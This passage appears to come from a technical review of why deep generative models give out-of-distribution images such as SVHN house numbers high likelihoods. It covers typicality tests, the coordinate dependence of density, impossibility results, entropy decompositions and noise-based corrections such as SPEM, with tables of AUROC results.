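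Wang and colleagues therefore test for correlations. They subtract an autoregressive model's prediction from each value of an image and rescale the error. If the image comes from the training distribution and the predictions are accurate, these errors form white noise, which means that they are uncorrelated. In an unfamiliar image, the model probably misses some of the structure, so errors at different positions tend to resemble each other. The Box–Pierce statistic measures this:

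$$Q=d\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\rho_l^{\,2},$$

where $d$ is the number of values and $\hat\rho_l$ is the estimated correlation between errors $l$ positions apart. For images, they include only the distances that correspond to vertical neighbors, since the others add mostly noise.

With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the white-noise test reached an AUROC of 0.83 on SVHN, compared with 0.16 for likelihood and 0.69 for a two-sided likelihood test. But for a model trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the white-noise test scored 0.62 on SVHN and the two-sided test scored 0.93.

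They also replaced the neural network with a single multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels of CIFAR-10. Its likelihoods were reversed even more severely, with an AUROC of 0.02 on SVHN, while the white-noise test based on it reached 0.95. They take the reversal as a reason to suspect the odd geometry of high dimensions rather than a defect of deep networks. I don't think the experiment can settle this, because a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, and the poor fit could equally have caused the reversal.

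The second result suggests that the benchmark is too easy. A linear model captures only simple correlations between pixels, so a detector can separate photographs from house numbers without using information about what they show. Wang and colleagues tried a harder comparison, between CIFAR-10 and the CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with it. The PixelCNN++ version scored only 0.58, although a version that first subtracted a VAE's reconstruction of the image reached 0.84.

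*The Signal in the Noise* applies a similar idea to flows. If an image is in-distribution, the 3,072 values of its noise point should look like independent draws from a Gaussian. The detector tests whether the values follow a Gaussian and whether they are uncorrelated, and uses whichever result is more unusual. For the CIFAR-10 model, it scored 0.946 on SVHN and 0.671 on CelebA. It is less reliable on images with large plain backgrounds, which leave visible patches in the noise even when the image comes from CIFAR-10.

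### Density-of-states estimation

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea of typicality to several statistics at once. In physics, the density of states describes how many configurations of a system share a given value of a property such as energy. The equivalent here is how common a given value of a statistic is among training inputs.

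For Glow, the method uses the log-likelihood, the noise term and the volume term. It fits a smoothed histogram to the training images' values for each. The score of a new image is the sum of the log-densities of its three values under these histograms. An image with a common likelihood can still score badly if its noise term is unusually low and its volume term unusually high. This happens with CIFAR-10 images under a model trained on CelebA, where the original typicality test failed.

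With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the method reached an AUROC of 0.973 on SVHN, compared with 0.870 for single-image typicality. Its AUROC was only 0.533 on CIFAR-10 images turned upside down. The advantage over typicality also depends on the model. With the flow-matching model above, the method scored 0.802 on SVHN and typicality scored 0.790.

### Probabilities for parts of an input

Bhumika K and colleagues collect many more statistics from one model, but again test batches. They use a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds a complex distribution by multiplying and averaging simpler ones. Each node in the circuit gives a probability for some of the input's variables. The method lists these probabilities for each input, averages the lists over the batch, and measures the distance from the average list that the circuit predicts for its own samples. The circuit's structure lets them calculate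 this prediction exactly, along with how much it should vary, so they can set the test's threshold without held-out data.

On five tabular datasets, with one class as training data, another as OOD data, and a target of 5% false alarms, the results were:

| Batch size | OOD batches caught, circuit | OOD batches caught, typicality | False alarms, circuit | False alarms, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
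| 1 | 0.040 | 0.119 | 0.037 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.716 | 0.352 | 0.065 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.987 | 0.608 | 0.086 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.851 | 0.178 | 0.753 |

The circuit method is much better than the typicality test for batches of 10 or more, but it is useless for single inputs, which it flags about equally often whether or not they are OOD. The comparison put the typicality test at somewhat of a disadvantage, because its reference was samples from the model instead of training data, a substitution that had already weakened it in the 2019 experiments.

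The false alarms on large batches come from the model's errors. No model matches its data perfectly, and averaging over 1,000 inputs makes a small mismatch visible. The circuit method has the same problem. For batches of 1,000 MNIST digits, its false-alarm rate was 0.178 when the images were shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and 0.823 at full size.

### Objections to the argument

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. Their example is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But the all-heads sequence is outside the typical set, which consists of sequences with close to 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence, say 75 heads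 followed by 25 tails, with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. If a set qualifies as the boundary of normal data by being small and probable, the new set is the better choice, and all heads counts as normal.

A sequence of all heads still looks wrong to most people. Dieleman explains in the blog post *typicality addendum* (2020) that this is because we think about the number of heads and ignore their order. There are about $2.4\times10^{23}$ sequences with 75 heads and only one with 100, so 75 heads is a far more probable count, even though each of those sequences is less probable than the all-heads sequence.

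The other objection is that if house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10, they must lie within its support, and a large enough collection of CIFAR-10 images would eventually include some. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible, though they concede that nobody can test it. They add that if the supports did overlap, no detector could be perfect, and a wrong model could detect outliers better than the true distribution. To demonstrate that a wrong model can do better, they treated one Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second on 40,000 of its samples. The second model detected CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the first.

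These two consequences seem tolerable to me. The center of the Gaussian lies within its support, yet a detector that flags points near the center will almost never raise a false alarm. An inaccurate model may also do better on one OOD dataset by luck. I find it much harder to accept that the CIFAR-10 distribution could produce images of house numbers.

The best reply for defenders of the typicality test is to base the argument on the model's distribution instead of the data's. Nalisnick and colleagues defined their test in terms of the model's typical set. A flow like Glow gives every image some density, so house numbers lie within the model's support even if they lie outside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution. Zhang and colleagues agree that the test can work on this basis, because if a model wrongly gives OOD images very high likelihoods, those likelihoods will be far from the training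 average.

Defenders of typicality can answer the coin objection by using it to check a hypothesis. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) argues that data count against a theory when they differ enough from what we would expect under it. Someone who sees 100 heads in a row has good reason to doubt that the coin lands heads 75% of the time, because a two-headed coin would explain the result far better. The sequence that Zhang and colleagues removed, 75 heads and then 25 tails, is also suspicious. Its likelihood is typical, but a test for correlation between neighboring flips would flag it.

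This reply leaves likelihood with no special status among the statistics one could check. No statistic can catch every departure (Zhang and colleagues prove this for single inputs), so the right choice depends on which departures one expects. The reply also gives up much of the original explanation. Typicality explains how a model can give house numbers a high density and still never generate them, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on animals and vehicles gives them such a high density.

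## What even a perfect density model cannot decide

Even if a model's density equals the true density of the training distribution at every point, an input's density does not settle whether the input is unfamiliar. A model trained on animals and vehicles may, however, give house numbers a high density simply because it estimated the density badly, in which case a better model would solve the problem.

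### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. The density is 1.8 at $x=0.9$ and 0.4 at $x=0.2$, so a detector that flags low densities treats 0.2 as the stranger input. Now record the same inputs as $z=x^4$. This loses no information, because anyone can recover $x$ by taking the fourth root. The change-of-variables formula divides the old density by the derivative of the map:

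$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|dz/dx|}=\frac{2x}{4x^3}=\frac{1}{2x^2}.$$

The input that was 0.9 now has a density of about 0.62, and the one that was 0.2 has a density of 12.5. The order has flipped because the map moves small numbers closer together and large ones farther apart. The map changes densities but not probabilities. The probability that an input falls between 0.1 and 0.2 is still 0.03, whichever coordinates describe that interval.

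Setting $z=x^2$ makes the density $2x/2x=1$ everywhere. Here $x^2$ is the cumulative distribution function, the probability that an input is no larger than $x$, and mapping inputs through their cumulative distribution function flattens any positive density on an interval. For inputs with many values, the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement takes the values in order and replaces each with the probability of a smaller one, given the values before it. This spreads the data evenly over a cube, where every input has the same density. A typicality test then accepts every point, because every negative log-likelihood equals the entropy. The classical rule selects the smallest region that holds 95% of the probability, but in the cube all such regions have the same volume, so none is smallest.

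Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a continuous and invertible change of coordinates should not change which inputs a detector flags. For example, a photograph of a house number shows the same thing after conversion to another file format, and an ideal classifier would give both versions the same label.

Density thresholds can violate this principle arbitrarily badly. For any positive density on a convex space and almost any positive score for the inputs, Le Lan and Dinh construct coordinates in which the density equals that score, by stretching just one of the input's values. Requiring a particular distribution in the new coordinates doesn't solve the problem. For inputs with at least two values, they construct a map that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of two chosen points. Two flows could therefore both turn the data into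 perfect Gaussian noise but differ in which of two images they place closer to the center.

In high dimensions, even an ordinary change of coordinates can have a large effect on density. Image files store brightness nonlinearly, and squaring the stored values (scaled from 0 to 1) roughly recovers the amount of light. Squaring leaves the density unchanged at a stored value of 0.5 and doubles it at 0.25. If one color image has all its 3,072 values near 0.25 and another has them near 0.5, squaring raises the darker image's log-density by about 3,072 bits relative to the brighter one's. Two reasonable ways of measuring light can therefore rank images very differently. The shift is almost as large as the 3,300-bit gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10, but it probably doesn't explain that gap, since the two datasets have similar average brightness.

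Le Lan and Dinh argue against treating stored pixel values as the natural coordinates, because cameras, film and image processing have already shaped those values for other purposes. They also give an example in which a perfect density in ordinary color values conflicts with what people see. They generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black. About one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark gray. A viewer would pick out the white pixels. But the black pixels, which are about 1,000 times as numerous as the white ones, also spread over 1,000 times as much of the color space. The two groups therefore have the same density, and a density threshold flags only the dark gray pixels. Those are indeed the rarest, but the density contains no information about which colors look different from black to a viewer.

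The coordinate argument can't explain PixelCNN's likelihood reversals, because PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabeling those values doesn't change their probabilities. But discrete models still depend on a similar choice, which is how finely to divide the outcomes. In an example from Li and colleagues, a collection is half dogs and half cats, with the dogs divided equally among 1,000 breeds and the cats among 10. A model of breeds makes each dog breed 100 times less probable than each cat breed, so dogs look far more anomalous. A model that only distinguishes dogs from cats gives both the same probability, which makes it better for detecting other animals.

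### Inputs with zero density

Zhang and colleagues point out that no change of coordinates can turn a density of zero into a positive one. If house numbers lie outside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, they have zero density in every coordinate system, while CIFAR-10 images always have positive density. A perfect model would then separate the two without error.

The two papers disagree because Le Lan and Dinh assume that the true density is positive for every possible input, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume that it is zero for the OOD inputs that matter. Le Lan and Dinh defend their premise by noting that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images would make every density positive. This is formally correct but not very persuasive, because with so little noise a house number's density would be so small that only an extreme change of coordinates could raise it above a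 typical photograph's. Their better defense is that people often use "anomaly" for rare events that sometimes happen under normal conditions, such as a fault that already appears in the training data. The densities of such events are not zero, so a change of coordinates can change their rank.

Whether or not the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap, a practitioner can't identify out-of-distribution images by looking for zero density, because a trained flow gives every image positive density. The practitioner has to choose a threshold above zero, and which images fall below it depends on the coordinates in which the density is expressed.

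### Every score has blind spots

Agreeing on coordinates would still not produce a detector that works against everything. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score there are other distributions on which it does no better than guessing, even if the score makes use of the true density. The proof builds such a distribution:

1. A detector reduces each input $x$ to a single number $\varphi(x)$ and decides from that number alone. Many inputs share the same number.
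2. Draw an input from the in-distribution $P$ and note its score. Replace the input with one that has the same score, favoring some of the candidates more than $P$ does. Call the distribution of these replacements $Q$.
3. $Q$ differs from $P$, because some inputs are now more common than before. But the scores have the same distribution under both.
4. Any threshold therefore flags the same share of inputs from $Q$ as from $P$, and the AUROC is 0.5.

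The construction works whenever some different inputs share a score. Any practical score for images meets this condition, since it reduces thousands of values to one.

A two-dimensional Gaussian illustrates the result. Let $P$ have two independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the density again depends only on the distance from the center. Zhang and colleagues move the samples in two ways that preserve this distance. The first flips the sign of $x_2$ whenever the two values have opposite signs, which leaves two of the four quadrants empty. The second moves every point along its circle around the center to the diagonal line where the two values are equal. For example, the point $(1,-2)$ moves to $(1,2)$ in the first variant and to about $(1.58,1.58)$ in the second. All three points have a density of 0.013 under $P$.

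Samples from the diagonal variant form a line, which is easy to see in a plot of just a few of them. But their log-densities are distributed exactly like those of samples from $P$, so neither likelihood nor the typicality test's score, the distance from the average likelihood, can tell the two apart. Larger batches don't help a test that uses only likelihoods. However, a detector that flagged points on the diagonal would have an AUROC of 1 against this variant, because samples from $P$ land exactly there with probability zero.

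The theorem rules out a score that is best against every kind of shift, so a detector can only be good relative to the shifts its user cares about. It doesn't guarantee that a detector will encounter any of the shifts it misses. It also doesn't explain the likelihood reversals. When a model assigns SVHN much higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, the two distributions of scores are very different, which is why a typicality test can catch batches of SVHN images.

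Zhang and colleagues assume full knowledge of the in-distribution. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that having only a finite training set creates a further problem. It considers an input space with arbitrarily many separate regions, where in-distribution data may occupy any selection of regions and OOD data any selection of the rest. A region without training examples could then belong to either side. The paper proves that uniform OOD detection is impossible under these conditions, which roughly means that no amount of training data is enough for every case.

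One response is to narrow the task. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) call detection against arbitrary distributions "fundamentally ill-posed" and aim instead to recover the support of the in-distribution. Everything outside the support is then OOD, whatever distribution it came from. This gives the task a definite answer but ignores shifts that stay inside the support, such as both variants of the Gaussian or a hospital's sudden run of patients with a condition that was rare in the training data.

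### Bayes' rule needs a second density

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of all inputs is OOD. As before, let $h_0$ be the density of in-distribution inputs and $h_1$ that of OOD inputs. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input is OOD:

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{\alpha\,h_1(x)}{\alpha\,h_1(x)+(1-\alpha)\,h_0(x)}.$$

Dividing this by the probability that the input is in-distribution gives the odds:

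$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{in-distribution}\mid x)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)}.$$

A perfect density model supplies only $h_0$. If 1% of inputs are OOD, an input whose density is 1,000 times as high under $h_1$ as under $h_0$ has a 91% probability of being OOD, while an input with equal densities has a 1% probability, however small those densities are. Li and colleagues conclude that estimating an input's density is a different task from estimating whether it came from another distribution. They write that, in general, knowing the density "tells us nothing" about the ratio of the two densities. That is true if $h_1$ could be anything, but if $h_1$ varies much less than $h_0$, a low $h_0$ is good evidence that the input is OOD.

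Their example has in-distribution inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The detector's model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean, and it flags inputs with low density, which are those far from that mean. The AUROC has an exact formula here, and a few cases show how little it depends on the quality of the fit:

| Mean of the model | KL divergence from the true distribution (nats) | AUROC |
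|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect fit) | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.921 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

The perfect model flags inputs far from 0 on either side, although OOD inputs are more common only on the right. Moving the model's mean to the left makes the detector treat larger numbers as more anomalous, as the likelihood ratio does, since $h_1(x)/h_0(x)=e^{2x-2}$ increases with $x$. The AUROC keeps improving as the mean goes to minus infinity, even though the model fits the data arbitrarily badly. Moving the mean to 1 worsens the fit as much as moving it to −1, but makes the detector no better than chance.

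This is not an argument for using bad models, because someone has to know that the OOD inputs lie on the right before choosing to move the mean to the left. If they were centered on −2 instead, a model with mean −1 would have an AUROC of 0.5. But better density estimation cannot supply that knowledge. Li and colleagues found the same conflict between density fit and OOD detection in real data. They modeled an image classifier's internal features for ImageNet with one Gaussian per class, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a cruder one. The model's likelihoods for ImageNet got worse, while its AUROC for detecting images of new classes steadily improved.

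### Choosing a reference distribution

A detector that thresholds a single density makes an assumption about $h_1$ without stating it. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, bring this assumption into the open. They define anomalies as inputs that are not concentrated relative to a known reference distribution. If the reference has density $r$, an input is anomalous when

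$$\frac{h_0(x)}{r(x)}\le\rho.$$

The definition of an anomaly therefore depends on the reference as well as the threshold $\rho$. Many popular methods, including Bishop's original proposal in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, use a uniform reference and leave only the threshold to choose.

Steinwart and colleagues also show that thresholding this ratio amounts to ordinary classification. Mix real data with artificial samples from the reference, and let $s$ be the share of real data. The probability that a given input is real is then

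$$P(\text{real}\mid x)=\frac{s\,h_0(x)/r(x)}{s\,h_0(x)/r(x)+1-s},$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $h_0(x)/r(x)$ exceeds $(1-s)/s$. With four real inputs for every artificial one, for example, the threshold is 0.25. This justifies the common trick of training a classifier to separate real data from made-up anomalies. It also lets researchers compare detectors without any OOD data, by counting classification errors on new real inputs and new reference samples. A low error rate only means that the detector works against the chosen reference, however. With a uniform reference over pixel values, a classifier only has to tell photographs from static, which it could do without learning anything that would help with house numbers.

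The two detectors gave different results for 0.9 and 0.2 because they correspond to different assumptions about anomalies. Thresholding the density of $x$ amounts to assuming that anomalies are uniform in $x$. Thresholding the density of $z=x^4$ amounts to assuming that they are uniform in $z$, which means they have density $4x^3$ in the original coordinate and mostly lie near 1. Fixing one anomaly distribution removes the discrepancy. If anomalies are uniform in $x$, the ratio $h_1/h_0$ is 1/1.8, or about 0.56, at 0.9 and 1/0.4, or 2.5, at 0.2. Changing to $z$ divides both densities by the same derivative, so the ratios stay the same.

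Thresholding the density can also be optimal for some references that aren't uniform. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) derive the condition for this in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The likelihood ratio of OOD to in-distribution data must depend on $x$ only through $h_0(x)$ and must rise as $h_0(x)$ falls. Inputs with the same in-distribution density must therefore have the same OOD density. A wider Gaussian around the same center would satisfy the condition for Gaussian data. The two variants from Zhang and colleagues violate it because they favor some parts of each circle over others.

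Using probability mass instead of density also avoids the coordinate problem, because a region's probability doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe it. But someone then has to choose the regions, as with the dog and cat breeds, and Le Lan and Dinh regard that choice as prior knowledge too. In practice, detectors that compare two likelihoods use a second model or an image compressor as the reference, which is at least a specific guess about what OOD inputs look like.

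Järve and colleagues hope for a more general solution. They suggest that it may always be possible to find coordinates in which OOD data are uniform, which would make thresholding the density optimal. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement provides such coordinates for any known, positive OOD density on a convex space. But constructing them requires knowing the distribution of the OOD data, which the detector does not have.

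## Why simple data receive high likelihood

Images of house numbers are simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles, and a model's likelihoods depend on how simple the data are as well as how familiar they are. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) separates these two effects with a standard identity.

### The entropy decomposition

Let $P$ be the distribution of the training data, $Q$ some other distribution with density $q$, and $p_\theta$ the density of the model. The average log-likelihood of inputs from $Q$ splits into two parts:

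$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta]=\mathbb{E}_Q[\log q]-\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p_\theta}\right]=-H(Q)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The same holds for $P$, and subtracting one equation from the other gives the gap between training data and other data:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

When the gap is positive, the model correctly assigns a higher average log-likelihood to data from $P$ than to data from $Q$. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)$ measures how badly the model describes data from $Q$, so this term reflects unfamiliarity. Training makes $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)$ small. The entropies don't depend on the model, and if $Q$ is much less spread out than $P$, their difference can outweigh the KL terms and make the gap negative.

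Suppose that $P$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, that the model matches it perfectly, and that $Q$ is a Gaussian with the same mean but a variance of 0.25. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)$ is 0.318 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)$ is 0. The entropy of $Q$ is 0.693 nats lower than that of $P$, so the average log-likelihood of inputs from $P$ minus that of inputs from $Q$ is $0.318-0.693=-0.375$ nats. Inputs from $Q$ therefore have the higher average log-likelihood. Moving the mean of $Q$ to $m$ adds $m^2/2$ to the KL divergence and leaves the entropy unchanged, so inputs from $P$ have the higher average log-likelihood once $m$ exceeds about 0.87.

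A higher average log-likelihood for $Q$ does not imply that most individual inputs from $Q$ score higher, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often they do. If the average for $Q$ is higher by $\mu$, and the variances of the two log-likelihoods add up to $\sigma^2$, then a random input from $Q$ scores higher than a random input from $P$ with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. For a single Gaussian value this bound is useless, although the true probability is about 70%. For 3,072 independent values, the small differences add up to a $\mu$ of 1,152 nats, while $\sigma$ is only about 40, so the probability is at least 99.8%.

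### How large the two parts are for images

The identity is true of any model and any data, so it explains the reversal only if the entropy difference really is the larger part. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure this, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The scores in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* allow a rough estimate, though. A model's average score on its own kind of data puts an upper limit on the entropy of that data. If we treat every model as a perfect fit to its own kind of data, the parts are as follows, in bits per dimension:

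| | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN as OOD data | FashionMNIST model, MNIST as OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution images | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| OOD images | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| OOD images, under a model trained on them | 2.057 | 1.262 |
| Estimated KL divergence for the OOD images | 0.332 | 0.571 |
| Estimated entropy difference | −1.407 | −1.696 |
| Gap | −1.075 | −1.125 |

The estimates are crude because no model fits perfectly. If the SVHN model fits badly, the true KL divergence is larger than 0.332, and the true entropy of SVHN is lower than its estimate by the same amount.

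The CIFAR-10 model needs about 1,020 extra bits per image for house numbers, which would be ample evidence of unfamiliarity if those bits could be measured separately. But they are outweighed by the entropy difference, which is about 4,320 bits in the other direction.

### Variance and curvature

The 2018 paper had already reached a similar conclusion by another route. It approximates the log-density near a point $x_0$ by a quadratic function and averages this over both distributions. If both have their mean at $x_0$, most terms cancel, leaving

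$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\!\big[\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q-\Sigma_P)\big].$$

Here $\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x_0)$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the log-density curves, and $\Sigma_Q$ and $\Sigma_P$ are the covariance matrices. Near a peak the log-density curves downward, so data that vary less stay closer to the peak and receive higher likelihood. In the Gaussian example, the curvature is −1 and $\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P$ is −0.75, so the formula gives 0.375 in favor of $Q$, as before.

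For images, the researchers worked this out for the version of Glow whose volume term is constant. The predicted advantage of SVHN over CIFAR-10 is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_z^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right),$$

where $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of the flow's noise distribution and the $\alpha$ values depend on its learned weights. The three numbers are the amounts by which SVHN's pixel variances, added up over the image, fall short of CIFAR-10's in each color channel. Because the $\alpha$ values are squared, the prediction is never negative, whatever the network has learned. That fits the finding that neither early stopping nor averaging several models removed the reversal.

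The paper also reports a direct test of the prediction. Moving pixel values toward middle gray, which reduces their variance, raised the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

The derivation depends on strong assumptions. The means are only roughly equal, differing by up to 38 of the 256 brightness levels at some positions. The quadratic approximation is accurate only near the average image, which real photographs don't resemble. The final formula does not apply to ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies from image to image. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) object that the volume terms differ considerably between datasets.

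There is also evidence that pixel variance does not explain the high likelihood. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* reports that adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images, but not to CIFAR-10 images, removed the reversal in Glow. The AUROC approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, or 2.5 brightness levels. Noise this faint closes only about 1% of the variance gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10, but it makes the images less smooth because neighboring pixels no longer match.

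The general formula with the full covariance matrices is compatible with this result. Photographs vary little in the directions that make neighboring pixels differ, so a model trained on them probably has a log-density that curves sharply in those directions, and a little noise there would greatly lower the likelihood.

### From datasets to single images

Entropy is a property of a distribution, but a detector usually scores one image at a time. For example, a collection of identical copies of one random-pixel image has zero entropy, lower than any varied collection. Yet Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns random pixels about 15.8 bits per dimension, so these copies would have extremely low likelihoods. Because the entropy is zero, the KL divergence from the collection to the model accounts for all of the average negative log-likelihood. Low entropy therefore leads to high likelihood only if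 the individual images are also simple in a way that suits the model.

A common measure of an image's simplicity is its size after lossless compression. A compressor stores an image in few bits when it can easily predict the pixels, for instance from their neighbors. Bits per dimension also measure compressed size, so the two are probably related.

Osada and colleagues tested the relationship in flows, measuring complexity as JPEG2000 file size divided by the number of pixel values. They trained five architectures on CIFAR-10: ordinary Glow, two with constant volume terms, and two built from residual networks. They then averaged blocks of pixels to make CIFAR-10 images simpler, added noise to make them more complex, and applied the same kind of averaging to images of pure noise.

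In all five architectures, simpler images were mapped to denser parts of the noise distribution, which meant closer to its center where that distribution was Gaussian. In the three flows with a variable volume term, that term also rose as images became simpler, so both parts of the log-likelihood increased. Because the researchers directly varied the images' complexity, this is better evidence that complexity affects likelihood than a comparison of SVHN with CIFAR-10, which differ in many other ways.

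They add a theoretical account of why simple images concentrate near the center, but they derive its main inequality analytically only for Gaussian data and rely on patterns in the experiments for images. They also find that complexity affects the likelihoods of PixelCNN++, which has no volume term, much as it affects those of the fixed-volume flows.

The same effect may explain why one version of the typicality test fails on SVHN. The test flags an image if its noise point lies too far from the Gaussian shell, but under a CIFAR-10 model, SVHN's noise points also lie close to the shell. Osada and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity increases these points' distance from the origin, simplicity reduces it, and the two effects happen to cancel.

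Their results with noise images support this. The test detected unaltered noise with an AUROC of 1.000. When they averaged the noise over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the AUROC fell to 0.369, and with a single flat color it returned to 1.000. The test failed only at intermediate complexity, as we would expect if the two influences cancel there. But the balance must depend on the model, because the same test reached an AUROC of 0.934 on SVHN with the residual flow in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox*.

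### Blurs and cartoons

Diffusion models show the same pattern at higher resolution. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the images to which these models assign the highest density. Their sampler removes noise in the usual random way down to a chosen noise level, then continues without randomness, which steers it toward a peak of the density.

With a CIFAR-10 model, the resulting image had a higher density than all 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image, at every noise level tried. On larger images, switching early, while much of the noise remained, produced blank images. Switching later produced cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and switching near the end produced blurry pictures. Ordinary sampling never returned images with such high densities.

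Karczewski and colleagues also blurred photographs of faces from the FFHQ dataset. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and more blur raised it further, so poor focus is another camera fault that can make an image score as more normal on a likelihood-based detector. Across 1,344 images, log-likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, as measured by PNG file size. That figure probably overstates the relationship among ordinary photographs, because six-sevenths of the images were blurred, some heavily, and blurring affects both quantities.

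### Adding noise to unfamiliar inputs

If low entropy causes the reversal, adding noise to OOD inputs should correct it. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* proves a version of this. If $Q'$ is $Q$ with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added to each of its $d$ values, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\log p_\theta]\ \ge\ \tfrac d2\log\!\left(e^{2H(Q)/d}+2\pi e\sigma^2\right)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

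The proof drops the nonnegative term $\mathrm{KL}(Q'\,\|\,p_\theta)$ and uses a standard lower bound on the entropy of a sum of independent variables. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the bound reaches zero when the noise variance is 0.75, the value at which $Q'$ equals $P$.

In the SVHN experiment, the researchers knew which images to add noise to. A real detector doesn't, so they propose Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), which estimates it:

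1. Pass the training images through ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and store the resulting feature vectors.
2. Find the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between the features of a new image and any stored vector.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ to the new image, with $\alpha=0.4$, so that less familiar images receive more noise.
4. Score the noisy image by its likelihood under a flow trained on the original data.

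A variant called SPEM-noise throws the image away and gives the flow only the noise, with $\alpha=0.1$. These are the AUROCs with a residual flow:

| Trained on | OOD data | Likelihood | SPEM | SPEM-noise | $\lambda$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
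| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM corrects the reversals, but the last column shows that its success comes from similarity. Similarity alone did as well or better on nine of the ten pairs in the study, and the researchers don't claim that SPEM improves on it. In SPEM-noise, the image affects the score only through $\lambda$. The flow measures the strength of the noise, and any other such measure would presumably work too.

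The paper shows that likelihood falls reliably as noise increases. It also interprets the success of SPEM-noise as evidence that entropy, rather than content, governs a flow's likelihoods. But almost all the information that separates house numbers from animals comes from a classifier trained on over a million labeled photographs, not from the flow.

One experiment was meant to show that the flow can improve detection when similarity is a weak signal. The researchers replaced $\lambda$ with random numbers that were slightly higher for in-distribution images and gave an AUROC of about 0.76 on their own. SPEM then scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on three dataset pairs, all with SVHN as the training data. This was better than the random numbers alone but much worse than the flow's likelihood without added noise, which scores at least 0.995 on these pairs.

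A test on distorted MNIST digits supports the same conclusion. SPEM and similarity alone scored within about 0.02 of each other on all 15 distortions. Both detected fog almost perfectly but scored only about 0.62 on rotated digits.

### Why the KL divergence does not compensate

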